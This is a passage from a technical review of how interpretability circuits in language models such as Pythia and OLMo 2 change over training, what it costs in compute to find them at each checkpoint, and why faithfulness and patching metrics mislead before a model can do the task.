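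The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads kept their role from one checkpoint to the next 95% of the time, relation heads 72%, and fact heads 48%. Fact heads became inactive another 29% of the time. Some of this switching is probably noise, because a head close to the 10% threshold can cross it after a tiny change and a single fact supplies only a few tokens.

They also report that the fact heads at the last intermediate checkpoint had a similarity of only 0.2 to those in the final model. However, that checkpoint came at 838 billion tokens and the final one at about 2.7 trillion. More than two-thirds of the training run separates them, so we can't tell much from this figure about how fast heads change near the end.

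The 32 MLP blocks seemed more stable than the heads, and most remained general. But the researchers used a threshold of 90% for MLP blocks and 10% for heads, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They also note that a whole block is more likely to look general simply because it contains many neurons.

### Does the algorithm stay the same?

If one name mover replaces another, the model may still solve IOI by the same steps. Tigges and colleagues tested this with path patching, which measures the influence of a sending head through a chosen set of receiving heads. The procedure is as follows:

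1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt, while holding all other heads at their original values. Record what the receivers would compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receivers with these recorded values, and measure the change in logit difference.

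They first worked out the IOI algorithm in the finished Pythia-160M. Name movers and copy suppression heads affect the output directly. As in GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, and they rely in turn on induction heads and, in the larger models, on duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated tokens. For each of these three steps, the researchers calculated

ratio = total absolute effect of heads with the expected role / total absolute effect of all heads

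In an invented example, three heads influence the name movers, with effects of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first two qualify as S-inhibition heads. The ratio is (1.2 + 0.6)/2.0, or 90%. At a later checkpoint, the first head's effect falls to 0.1, but a new head with an effect of 1.1 also qualifies. The ratio is now (0.1 + 0.6 + 1.1)/2.0, which is still 90%. Because the heads are classified again at each checkpoint, the ratio can stay constant when one S-inhibition head takes over from another, but it falls if heads with unknown roles take over.

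The ratios were calculated at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of larger models up to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. None shifted sharply when individual heads changed roles.

This is the best evidence so far that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change, but it has limits. A ratio just over 50% leaves almost half the effect to heads outside the expected roles. The test for induction and duplicate-token heads was also loose, since a head needed only to score above average and pass a manual check. The ratios begin only once all the component types are present, so they can't show whether the model used a different method before that. The researchers ran this test only on IOI, which has few plausible solutions, and they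 say harder tasks may behave differently.

The algorithm also varies somewhat between models. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads work against the right answer on IOI, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name.

### How much do circuits overlap?

Tigges and colleagues also compared circuits without considering what their components do. They calculated the Jaccard similarity between the components in each checkpoint's circuit and those in earlier circuits, and smoothed the result:

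smoothed similarity now = 0.5 × previous smoothed similarity + 0.5 × similarity now

This follows the paper's description of an exponentially weighted average over all earlier checkpoints, but the printed formula uses the previous unsmoothed value, which would average only two checkpoints. Smoothing makes long-term trends easier to see but hides brief changes. If the similarity is steady at 0.8 and drops to 0.4 for one checkpoint, the smoothed curve falls only to 0.6, then recovers to 0.7 and 0.75 at the next two checkpoints.

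Larger models had higher smoothed circuit similarity and fewer sudden drops. There were exceptions, and the gendered-pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training. In an unsmoothed comparison of each circuit with the final one, components came and went at every checkpoint, but similarity tended to rise.

Rising similarity to the final circuit is weak evidence that a circuit is becoming more stable. If a few components were swapped at random at every checkpoint, at a constant rate, later circuits would still resemble the final one more than early circuits do, because fewer swaps would remain. A better test of growing stability is whether circuits from checkpoints a fixed number of tokens apart become more alike as training progresses.

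Changes in circuit size complicate the comparison further, because a circuit that grows from 40 components to 80 has a similarity of only 0.5 even if it keeps all the original ones. In Pythia, circuit size sometimes stayed stable and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern across models or tasks. However, larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and average number of components was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. But Pythia has only six model sizes in this range, so a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

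In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) kept the number of edges fixed to avoid the problem of changing circuit size. They continued training GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on invented biographies and ran EAP-IG at successive checkpoints. For GPT-2 small they kept 8,000 edges, about a quarter of the total, so two random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 0.14. The circuits grew steadily more similar to the final one, which would also happen under random drift.

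Their second measure doesn't refer to the final circuit. They divided each edge's absolute score by the total, so that the shares P add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −(sum over edges of P × log P)

Entropy is high when many edges have similar scores and low when a few score much higher than the rest. Four edges with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94. In all four models the entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The change came at epoch 7 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the other two. Ou and colleagues interpret this as a shift from forming a circuit to optimising it.

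They tested this interpretation in GPT-2 small by taking the edges chosen at one checkpoint and running that circuit with the weights from every other checkpoint. They used edges from four checkpoints: the first, the ones just before and just after the turning point, and the last. By the end of training, the circuits with edges from the two later checkpoints performed 54% better on average than those with edges from the two earlier ones. This suggests that the choice of edges matters as well as the weights. But the average combines the checkpoints on either side of the turning point with the first and last ones, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement happened at the turning point.

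Circuits can also be faithful throughout fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a narrower task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) applied EAP-IG to mathematical tasks before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks at every checkpoint, although the model's accuracy improved considerably. Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model it came from, so a circuit can be faithful to a model that performs poorly. The high scores also don't imply that the model used the same mechanism before and after fine-tuning.

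### Reuse and necessity in OLMo 2

A circuit for a whole task can hide differences between individual prompts. Li and Subramani therefore found a separate circuit for each of 500 prompts per task and measured how much the circuits had in common. They examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. Eight checkpoints came from the main stage of training, on about 4 trillion tokens. The other two came from annealing runs, in which the developers continued training on about 51 billion tokens of selected data while lowering the learning rate.

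For each prompt, they scored the model's 272 attention heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%, or about 27. They defined the task circuit as the components that appear in at least 95% of the prompts' circuits. Reuse is then

reuse = average over prompts of (components also in the task circuit / components in the prompt's circuit)

If 12 of a prompt's 27 components belong to the task circuit, reuse for that prompt is 44%.

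Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. It fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse was 19–26% on IOI, 7–19% on addition and 15% or less on the other tasks. Annealing raised it to 30–33% on the colour questions and lowered it to 7% on IOI.

High early reuse may reflect components that the model uses for almost any prompt, rather than a consistent method for these tasks. Accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions was still near chance, and it stayed there for most of the main stage. Similarly, Li and Subramani found that, in five finished models from other families, removing one task's EAP-IG circuit damaged performance on a different task about as much as removing that second task's own circuit did. Circuits for two different tasks in the same model had an average Jaccard similarity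 of 0.56. Overlap between checkpoints may therefore reflect shared general-purpose components unless it clearly exceeds the overlap between unrelated tasks.

Their other measure, necessity, tests whether the task circuit matters more than other components. They set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy, then did the same for a random control set outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. The control is needed because removing that many components damages the model anyway. They calculated

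necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

On IOI, with task circuits built from the top 30% of components per prompt, necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but only 9–13% after annealing. One explanation is that the model came to rely less on the components that most prompts share. But necessity can also fall because removing the control set does more damage. Suppose normal accuracy is 100% and removing the circuit lowers it to 30%. Necessity is then 60% if removing the control set leaves accuracy at 90%, but only 10% if it leaves accuracy at 40%.

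In a model with so few components, the damage from removing a circuit may not be specific to that circuit. On the colour questions after annealing, removing the larger task circuit lowered accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while removing the random control set lowered it to 38–63%. With circuits built from the top 10%, removing the control did as much damage as removing the circuit.

The circuit can also shrink, because it includes only components shared by 95% of prompts. If prompts begin to use different components, there are fewer to remove. Necessity could then fall even if every prompt still depended heavily on its own circuit.

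### Growing stability and falling reuse

The Pythia circuits grew more like the final circuit during training, while the OLMo 2 circuits had less and less in common from one prompt to the next. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies made different comparisons:

| Study | How it selected components | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Smallest circuit that keeps 80% of performance on a task | Circuits from different checkpoints |
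| Ou and colleagues | Fixed number of top-scoring edges for a set of facts | Each circuit with the final one |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Components with a large enough contribution to the prediction | Components in each role with those in the final model |
| Xu | Heads with a strong induction attention pattern | The first set of induction heads with the final set |
| Li and Subramani | Top 10% of components for each prompt | Circuits for different prompts at the same checkpoint |

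Both trends could occur in one model. For example, every prompt might rely on heads A and B early in training, while later half the prompts rely on A and B and the other half on C and D. A circuit for the whole task would contain all four heads at every later checkpoint, so its similarity from one of these checkpoints to the next would be 1. Reuse would still have fallen from 100% to zero, because no head would be shared by 95% of the prompts.

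None of these studies calculated both measures on the same checkpoints, so it isn't known whether this happened in Pythia or OLMo 2. IOI is also the only task the two studies share. The models' training also differed. Pythia's whole run was 300 billion tokens, while most of the fall in reuse in OLMo 2 came somewhere between 76 and 399 billion. The sharpest change on IOI in OLMo 2 followed a switch to different training data. The Pythia models never went through such a switch, so the stability of their IOI algorithm is no evidence that it would survive one.

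## What does it cost to cover a whole training run?

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits at 154 checkpoints, while Li and Subramani used ten. How many a study can afford depends mainly on how often it has to run the model:

total passes = checkpoints × tasks × examples × passes per example × repeats

A pass is one forward or backward run through the model on one example. A repeat is a rerun of the analysis on resampled prompts. Researchers need repeats to compute error bars.

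Studies divide this budget very differently. Li and Subramani used ten checkpoints, six tasks and 500 prompts per task, with a separate circuit for each prompt, which makes 30,000 circuits. Tigges and colleagues used six model sizes, four tasks and 154 checkpoints, which makes 3,696 circuits, each based on 70 or 200 prompts. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) required a separate circuit for every concept at several checkpoints, and used EAP-IG because exact patching on that scale would have taken too much compute.

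### Passes per checkpoint

Researchers count the forward passes needed for exact patching differently. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count two per edge per example. *Reason to Rote* (2025) counts three per component, and Zhang and colleagues count one per edge. Patching an edge takes a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run, but the first two are the same for every edge. A researcher who saves the activations from those two runs needs only one new run per edge, so 30,000 edges take 30,002 passes per example instead of 60,000 or 90,000. Even so, Méloux and colleagues limited exact edge scoring to GPT-2 small because of the compute it requires.

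ACDC also takes one forward pass per candidate edge, as *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a circuit discovery toolkit, notes. Syed and colleagues write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of components, but the number of edges grows only roughly with the square of the number of components. A more practical drawback is that ACDC has to test edges in order, while exact patching can test them in parallel on all available GPUs.

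EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. EAP-IG takes the same two forward passes to collect the activations, plus a forward and a backward pass for each blend of the two prompts. With five blends, EAP-IG takes seven forward and five backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, as Nanda estimates, EAP takes the equivalent of 4 forward passes and EAP-IG 17.

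### A worked budget

Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, but the heads and the MLP block in each layer work in parallel, so no edges run from heads to the MLP block in their own layer. It therefore has 32,347 edges, 144 fewer than GPT-2 small's 32,491. The table rounds this to 30,000 and assumes one task, no repeats, and a set of prompts small enough to process as one batch, so each pass covers all the prompts.

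| Method | Forward passes per checkpoint | Backward passes per checkpoint | Forward passes, 154 checkpoints | Backward passes, 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 30,000 | 0 | 4,620,000 | 0 |
| Exact patching of every head and MLP block | 156 | 0 | 24,024 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 | 308 | 154 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 7 | 5 | 1,078 | 770 |
| Binary search for circuit size | 11 | 0 | 1,694 | 0 |

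EAP-IG's total is equivalent to about 2,600 forward passes, roughly 1,800 times less than exact edge patching.

The last row shows the compute needed to check circuits, which is easy to overlook. Tigges and colleagues' limit of 5% of the edges leaves 1,500 possible sizes here. A binary search over them takes 11 evaluations, so it needs more forward passes than the scoring. When backward passes are included, the search takes less compute than the scoring, but only if the code keeps the corrupted activations. If it recomputes them for each evaluation, the search takes 3,388 forward passes and more compute than EAP-IG. These passes are also slower than ordinary ones, because every component receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs.

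Researchers have found ways to avoid this search. Ou and colleagues fixed the number of edges for each model at a level that kept over 70% of its performance, so their method can't measure circuit size. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject–verb agreement in Pythia models and looked for the smallest set of neurons with at least half the full effect. Finding the exact number would have taken too much compute, so they tested only powers of two and interpolated. If 32 neurons reached 44% and 64 reached 56%, their estimate would be about 45 neurons.

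The gap between exact and approximate methods grows with model size. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives about 1.6 million edges. Exact patching at every checkpoint would take about 245 million passes through a model with 17 times as many weights. EAP-IG still needs seven forward and five backward passes per checkpoint, and the binary search needs 17 evaluations instead of 11.

Error bars take a lot of compute with any method. Méloux and colleagues generated 100 resampled datasets and reran the whole analysis on each. Doing this for one task at all 154 checkpoints of the smaller model would take 107,800 forward and 77,000 backward passes for EAP-IG, plus 169,400 forward passes for the binary searches. Covering four tasks would quadruple all three numbers.

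Yao and colleagues report that scoring all of Pythia-1B's MLP neurons at one token position with RelP took about 40 seconds on one A40 GPU, using 400 examples. A version with integrated gradients took about two minutes. A single causal test took one or two seconds, so testing all 131,072 neurons would take 36 to 73 hours per checkpoint. Over 154 checkpoints, the causal tests would take at least 234 days, while RelP would take under two hours.

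Pass counts are only a rough guide to these times. Scoring took about 0.1 seconds per example, while a causal test on 192 examples took about 0.01 seconds or less per example. One forward and one backward pass should take only about three times as long as a forward pass alone. Yao and colleagues computed the scores in batches of four, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Weights, loading and memory

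A half-precision copy of a model takes two bytes per weight, or 5.6 GB for Pythia-2.8B. All 154 checkpoints take about 50 GB for Pythia-160M, 860 GB for Pythia-2.8B, and 3.7 TB for Pythia-12B. Repeating a study on several training runs multiplies both the storage and the number of passes. Storing every checkpoint from the ten Pythia-410M runs that Yao and colleagues used would take about 1.3 TB.

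Downloading 860 GB takes about two hours at a sustained one gigabit per second. A researcher can delete each checkpoint after analysing it, but then has to download everything again to add a task or fix a mistake.

Loading time depends on how the researcher orders the work. If the script finishes all tasks and repeats on one checkpoint before moving to the next, it loads a model 154 times. If it runs one task on every checkpoint before starting the next task, four tasks require 616 loads. Repeating that whole sequence 100 times requires 61,600 loads. If each load took 30 seconds, for example, loading would take 77 minutes, about 5 hours or about 21 days, respectively.

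Memory limits the number of examples in each batch. EAP and EAP-IG store the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs of every sender at every token. Pythia-2.8B has 1,057 senders, counting the token embeddings, and each outputs 2,560 numbers per token. For 70 prompts of 15 tokens, that is 2.8 billion numbers, or 5.7 GB in half precision, about as much as the weights themselves. The backward pass also needs other intermediate values. Tigges and colleagues chose 70 IOI prompts partly because they fitted more easily into GPU memory, and because larger sets hadn't given significantly better results. Smaller batches would also have solved the memory problem, but would have required more passes.

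The gradients at the receivers don't need to be kept, because the code can multiply them by the saved differences as the backward pass reaches each layer. At four bytes each, the 30,000 finished edge scores take 120 KB per checkpoint and about 18 MB for the whole run. Keeping a separate score for each of 70 prompts raises the total for the run to 1.3 GB, or 69 GB for Pythia-2.8B.

### What the Pythia study spent

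Tigges and colleagues worked for two months on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. They say their experiments would need at most all eight GPUs for one month, or about 5,800 GPU-hours. They estimate that a quarter of the machine's capacity would be enough in practice. That would be about 1,400 GPU-hours if they meant a quarter of one month's capacity, or 2,900 if they meant a quarter of two months' capacity.

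This averages 23 or 47 minutes for each of the 3,696 circuits. But the total also covers tests of whether the IOI algorithm stays the same. Confirming what a circuit does can take far more compute than finding it, because the tests use path patching, which needs about two new passes for each sending head, and the algorithm has three steps to test. That comes to as many as 864 forward passes per checkpoint in Pythia-160M, which has 144 heads, and 6,144 in Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024.

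This explains why they tested the algorithm at only about a third of the larger models' checkpoints. If they spaced the tests evenly, the gaps were about 6 billion tokens long, and they could have missed a shorter departure from the usual algorithm.

To save compute, the study left the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models out of both analyses. These models learned IOI more slowly than the mid-sized models, so the study has no circuits that might explain its most surprising learning curves.

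### Which checkpoints to keep

Using fewer checkpoints reduces all the work involved, including downloads. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints: all those up to step 1,000, then steps 3,000 and 13,000, and every 10,000 steps after that. For OLMo 2, it roughly doubles the step number each time up to step 512,000, then samples more densely near the end. For OLMo 3, it restarts this pattern at each training stage so that it samples the early part of each stage densely.

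Testing only selected checkpoints can miss a brief change between two of them. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found such a change on IOI in *Copying Before Suppression*. For a period early in training, Pythia models pick the repeated name, which is wrong, more often than the correct one. At step 2,000, its worst checkpoint, Pythia-160M picks the correct name only 31.7% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Pythia-410M also does worst at step 2,000, which is not in the list of 27 checkpoints.

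Even the full set of checkpoints can be too coarse. In Pythia-160M, head 8.9 eventually helps suppress the repeated name. The share of its attention on the second mention of that name rises from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000, but the released checkpoints can't show whether the rise took 50 steps or 900. Dahiya and Blondin also used a separately trained 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps around this period. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, but that timing can't be assumed to hold for the official run.

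A late first checkpoint can hide the start of a mechanism. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 1B at six checkpoints, the first after 21 billion tokens. By then the model could already copy a label that appeared twice in the prompt, so the study can't show when that ability began. The model learned later not to give a label when every label had appeared only once. It wrongly gave one on 60% of such prompts at 315 billion tokens and on 13% at 839 billion. The change happened somewhere in those 524 billion tokens, which is more than Pythia's entire training run.

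A researcher can try to avoid this problem with a coarse-to-fine search, testing widely spaced checkpoints first and then adding more wherever two neighbours differ. For example, a search of the 143 checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards could start with every sixteenth one plus the last, which makes ten. If a single change falls between two of these, four more tests narrow it to the gap between two adjacent checkpoints, for a total of 14 tests.

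This works only if the first round detects the change. In Yao and colleagues' study, Pythia-1B needed an estimated 42 neurons at the subject position at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Some of this variation may be estimation error, but a first round that included only steps 8,000 and 50,000 would have shown almost no difference and given no reason to test the steps between them.

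The measurement that guides the search also matters. Accuracy takes little compute to measure, but Pythia-1B already made verbs agree with their subjects 99% of the time at step 2,000. Two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information at that point, while by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. A search guided by accuracy would have concentrated on the first 2,000 steps and missed this change.

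Training loss can also guide the choice of checkpoints with little extra compute, but results are mixed. In two of the ten Pythia-410M runs, the number of neurons needed rose sharply at steps 83,000 and 123,000, the same steps where the loss spiked. But Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia-160M's loss kept falling smoothly while the model was getting IOI wrong. It is therefore safer to compare circuit scores in the first round and use loss spikes only to choose extra checkpoints.

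### How spacing changes the apparent speed of change

Uneven spacing can make a constant rate of change look like a trend. Suppose a circuit always has 100 components and loses 1% of its original ones every 1,000 steps, with new components replacing them and none returning. If a share k survives from one checkpoint to the next, the circuits have 100k components in common and 200 − 100k in total, so

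Jaccard similarity = k / (2 − k)

A researcher who compares neighbouring checkpoints and doubles the step number each time would get these results:

| Steps compared | 1,000 and 2,000 | 4,000 and 8,000 | 16,000 and 32,000 | 64,000 and 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of components that survive | 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The circuit seems to become less and less stable, although it changes at a constant rate. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced 1,000 steps apart, the circuit's similarity between each checkpoint and the next would always be 0.98.

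Dividing by the distance between checkpoints removes the distortion. For circuits of equal size, the surviving share is k = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, and

rate of change = −ln(k) / distance between checkpoints

The rate is 0.010 per thousand steps in both the first comparison, where k is 0.99 and the distance is 1,000 steps, and the last, where k is 0.53 and the distance is 64,000 steps. The correction can't recover changes that reversed between the two checkpoints, and it becomes unreliable once few components survive. Comparing only pairs of checkpoints that are the same number of tokens apart makes the formula unnecessary, but leaves fewer pairs to compare.

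Smoothing has a similar problem. The moving average that Tigges and colleagues describe halves the weight of the past at every checkpoint, whatever the distance. Pythia's first checkpoints are one step apart and the later ones 1,000, so the past loses half its weight over 2.1 million tokens at the start and over 2.1 billion later. A researcher could fix this by choosing a half-life h in tokens and giving the past a weight of

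0.5^(distance / h)

With a half-life of 2.1 billion tokens, the weight on past values falls to 50% after 1,000 steps and 12.5% after 3,000. If the weight instead halved at every checkpoint, dropping two thirds of the checkpoints would make the same formula smooth over three times as much training.

### Cheaper measurements at each checkpoint

Scoring heads and MLP blocks instead of edges makes exact patching practical. Pythia-1B has 144 such components. If each test takes one or two seconds, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments, a single A40 can test them all at all 154 checkpoints in 6 to 12 hours. Testing the model's 27,545 edges would take 49 to 98 days. Exact patching quickly becomes impractical for finer units. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

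Component scores can't show how the components are connected. In Pythia-1B, many of the neurons that carry the subject's number stayed important while the leading head changed. Yao and colleagues tested the connections and found that these neurons had gradually shifted from one head's route to the other's. To limit computation, they tested connections only for the 32 neurons with the highest RelP scores at each checkpoint.

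Kramár and colleagues recommend the same two-stage approach, using scores that take little compute to choose candidates for exact patching. If a researcher ranks edges with EAP-IG and then tests the top 500 at each checkpoint, the tests take 77,000 passes across the whole run. Testing all 30,000 edges would take 60 times as many.

An edge that the gradient filter misses never reaches the second stage, and the number of missed edges may change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 8.9's attention to the repeated name rose from 0.9% to 93% by the end of training. Attention saturation could make the filter miss such a head just as it becomes important, unless the researcher adds AtP\*'s attention correction.

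The researcher also has to select candidates afresh at each checkpoint. Selecting heads in the final model and following them backwards takes less work, but in Yao and colleagues' study no model had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. Dahiya and Blondin made one selection at each end of training. The head they chose in the mature Pythia-160M had almost no effect at step 2,000. They had to search that checkpoint separately to find what was causing its errors, and 21 of its 144 heads passed the first stage of selection.

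Filtering by attention pattern takes even less compute, since one forward pass gives the patterns of all heads. But Xu found in OLMoE that a head can lose its induction pattern and still matter for the task.

Storing each example's edge scores in a table before averaging them saves the most compute when calculating error bars. EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching all score an edge by averaging over examples, so a researcher can simulate a resampled dataset by drawing examples from the table and averaging their scores. This gives the same result as running the model again, and with 100 resampled datasets it avoids 99% of the scoring passes. ACDC can't use this shortcut because it tests each edge in a model from which it has already removed other edges, and changing the examples can change which edges those are.

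The binary searches used to check the circuits still take 169,400 passes, because each resampled dataset can produce a different circuit and measuring its faithfulness takes new passes. Fixing the number of edges and evaluating each circuit once would reduce this to 15,400. Measuring how the circuit would change with new sentence templates or in another training run also requires running a model again, rather than reusing stored scores.

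## What do the scores mean before the model can do the task?

EAP-IG returns a score for every edge at every checkpoint, even at step 0, when the weights are still random. But as Tigges and colleagues warned, circuits from early checkpoints are generally not meaningful. A circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's performance on a task, and early in training that performance is close to zero. The formulas still return a number because they divide by the performance anyway.

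### Dividing by almost nothing

Take a finished model with a logit difference of 3.0 on clean prompts and −3.0 on corrupted ones. Patching one head shifts the logit difference by 0.6. At an early checkpoint, the two averages are 0.04 and −0.04, and patching the same head shifts the result by 0.02. The normalised effects are

late: 0.6 / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 0.10

early: 0.02 / (0.04 − (−0.04)) = 0.25

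The head seems two and a half times as important at the early checkpoint, although its raw effect there is thirty times smaller.

The early score would be correct if the gap between clean and corrupted prompts really were 0.08. But a researcher has to estimate that gap from a sample. Suppose there are 70 prompt pairs and the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The standard error of the average is then 0.5/√70, or about 0.06. Keeping the patch's shift at 0.02 for simplicity, different samples could give these scores:

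| Estimated gap | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised effect | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

About 9% of samples would give a negative gap, which flips the sign of every head's score and makes helpful heads look harmful. In the finished model, even if the standard deviation were 2 logits, a gap one standard error too high or too low would still give a score between 0.096 and 0.104. Reducing the standard error at the early checkpoint to a tenth of the gap would take about 3,900 prompt pairs.

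The problem gets worse if the researcher divides for each prompt before averaging, as *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does when measuring faithfulness. Suppose the circuit recovers 5.4 of a gap of 6.0 on one prompt, and moves the logit difference by 0.5 on another prompt where the gap is only 0.02. Averaging first gives 5.9/6.02, or 98%. Dividing first gives 90% and 2,500%, which average to 1,295%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent for the IOI circuit in a finished model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, conclude that such extreme scores come mostly from prompts on which the model's own behaviour is weak, not from bad circuits. At an early checkpoint, the model's behaviour is weak on nearly every prompt.

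Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, give an example from a finished Llama model answering a marketing question. Their metric was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The model scored −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives this circuit a faithfulness of 2.15, although the circuit favours the right answer and the model doesn't. They propose a bounded score instead:

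bounded faithfulness = 1 − min(|clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupted|, 1)

It treats overshooting and undershooting alike and always lies between 0 and 1, so a single prompt can't dominate an average. The circuit in the example scores 0. But the denominator is still small. With a gap of 0.08, a circuit that misses the model's logit difference by 0.08 scores 0, while the same miss would score 0.99 in the finished model, where the gap is 6.0.

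### An 80% target at chance performance

In the finished model above, a circuit meets Tigges and colleagues' target of 80% if its logit difference is at least

−3.0 + 0.8 × 6.0 = 1.8

which is 4.8 logits above the corrupted value. At the early checkpoint, the target is

−0.04 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.024

or only 0.064 logits above it. If the logit differences of small random circuits vary around the corrupted value with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 10% of them will pass at the early checkpoint and practically none at the late one. A binary search makes an accidental pass more likely because it tests about 11 sizes. Each pass also sends the search towards smaller circuits, so it may report a circuit of just a few edges.

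If the small early gap is instead the sum of tiny contributions from thousands of edges, no circuit within the search limit of 5% of the edges will reach the target. A plot of circuit size could therefore swing between a few edges and no circuit at all while the model hardly changes.

Performance below chance causes a different problem. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gives the repeated name a higher logit than the correct name on about two thirds of IOI prompts. Suppose its logit difference is −0.5 on clean prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones. If the target is 80% of the clean score, a circuit needs to score at least −0.4, and an empty circuit passes because it gives the corrupted score of 0.5. With the normalised formula, a circuit passes only if it scores −0.3 or lower, so it must reproduce the model's error. Such a circuit may be real, but it picks the repeated name, so its overlap with a later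 IOI circuit shows how many components the two behaviours share, not how stable one mechanism is.

Some definitions of faithfulness avoid the division. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) allows faithfulness to be measured as the absolute or squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's. When the model performs at chance, almost any circuit looks faithful by this measure, since even an empty circuit's score in the early example differs from the model's by only 0.08 logits.

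*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counts how often the circuit and the model choose the same answer, whether or not it is correct. This measure works well for a model that makes systematic mistakes. But an untrained or barely trained model may always favour one of two names, and a circuit with the same bias would agree with it almost every time without using the rest of the sentence.

### How the metric changes the shape of the curve

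Early in training, a model's predictions are close to overall word frequencies. It gives "Mary" a very low probability after any text, because "Mary" is a rare word. This affects some patching metrics far more than others.

The table below is for a hypothetical head that adds exactly 1 to the right name's logit throughout training, while other components gradually raise that logit further. At the start, the right name has a probability of 0.1% and the most likely other word has 5%. Each entry shows how much removing the head's contribution changes the metric.

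| Probability of the right name | 0.1% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log probability | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Probability difference | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit difference gives the same result at every stage, which is correct because the head never changes. It has no threshold and doesn't level off. Its main weakness is that it can also rise when a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit instead of raising the right one's, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

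Log probability works well early in training but saturates later. Once the model is nearly certain of the right name, removing a head's one-logit contribution barely changes the log probability, so the head seems to matter less than it did before. Log probability also rises when the model learns only that some name should come next, which doesn't affect the logit difference.

Probability difference is almost flat at first. The head's apparent effect then grows more than 300-fold before falling, so a head that never changed seems to emerge suddenly and then decline. In the Pythia study, performance on the two tasks scored by probability difference could therefore appear to rise more abruptly than on the other two, even if the logits grew at the same rate on all four.

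KL divergence follows a similar curve. It is also computed over the whole vocabulary, so early in training a patch that slightly changes the probability of "the" can affect the score more than one that changes the probabilities of the names. Wu and colleagues had numerical problems with it even in fully trained models.

Here, an answer counts as correct when the right name scores higher than every other token, so removing the head changes accuracy only at the one stage where it makes another word the top prediction. If accuracy instead compares only the two names, the threshold is a logit difference of zero, and an untrained model's logit difference is usually close to that. A patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.05 can then turn many answers from right to wrong.

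### An in-context learning circuit at immature checkpoints

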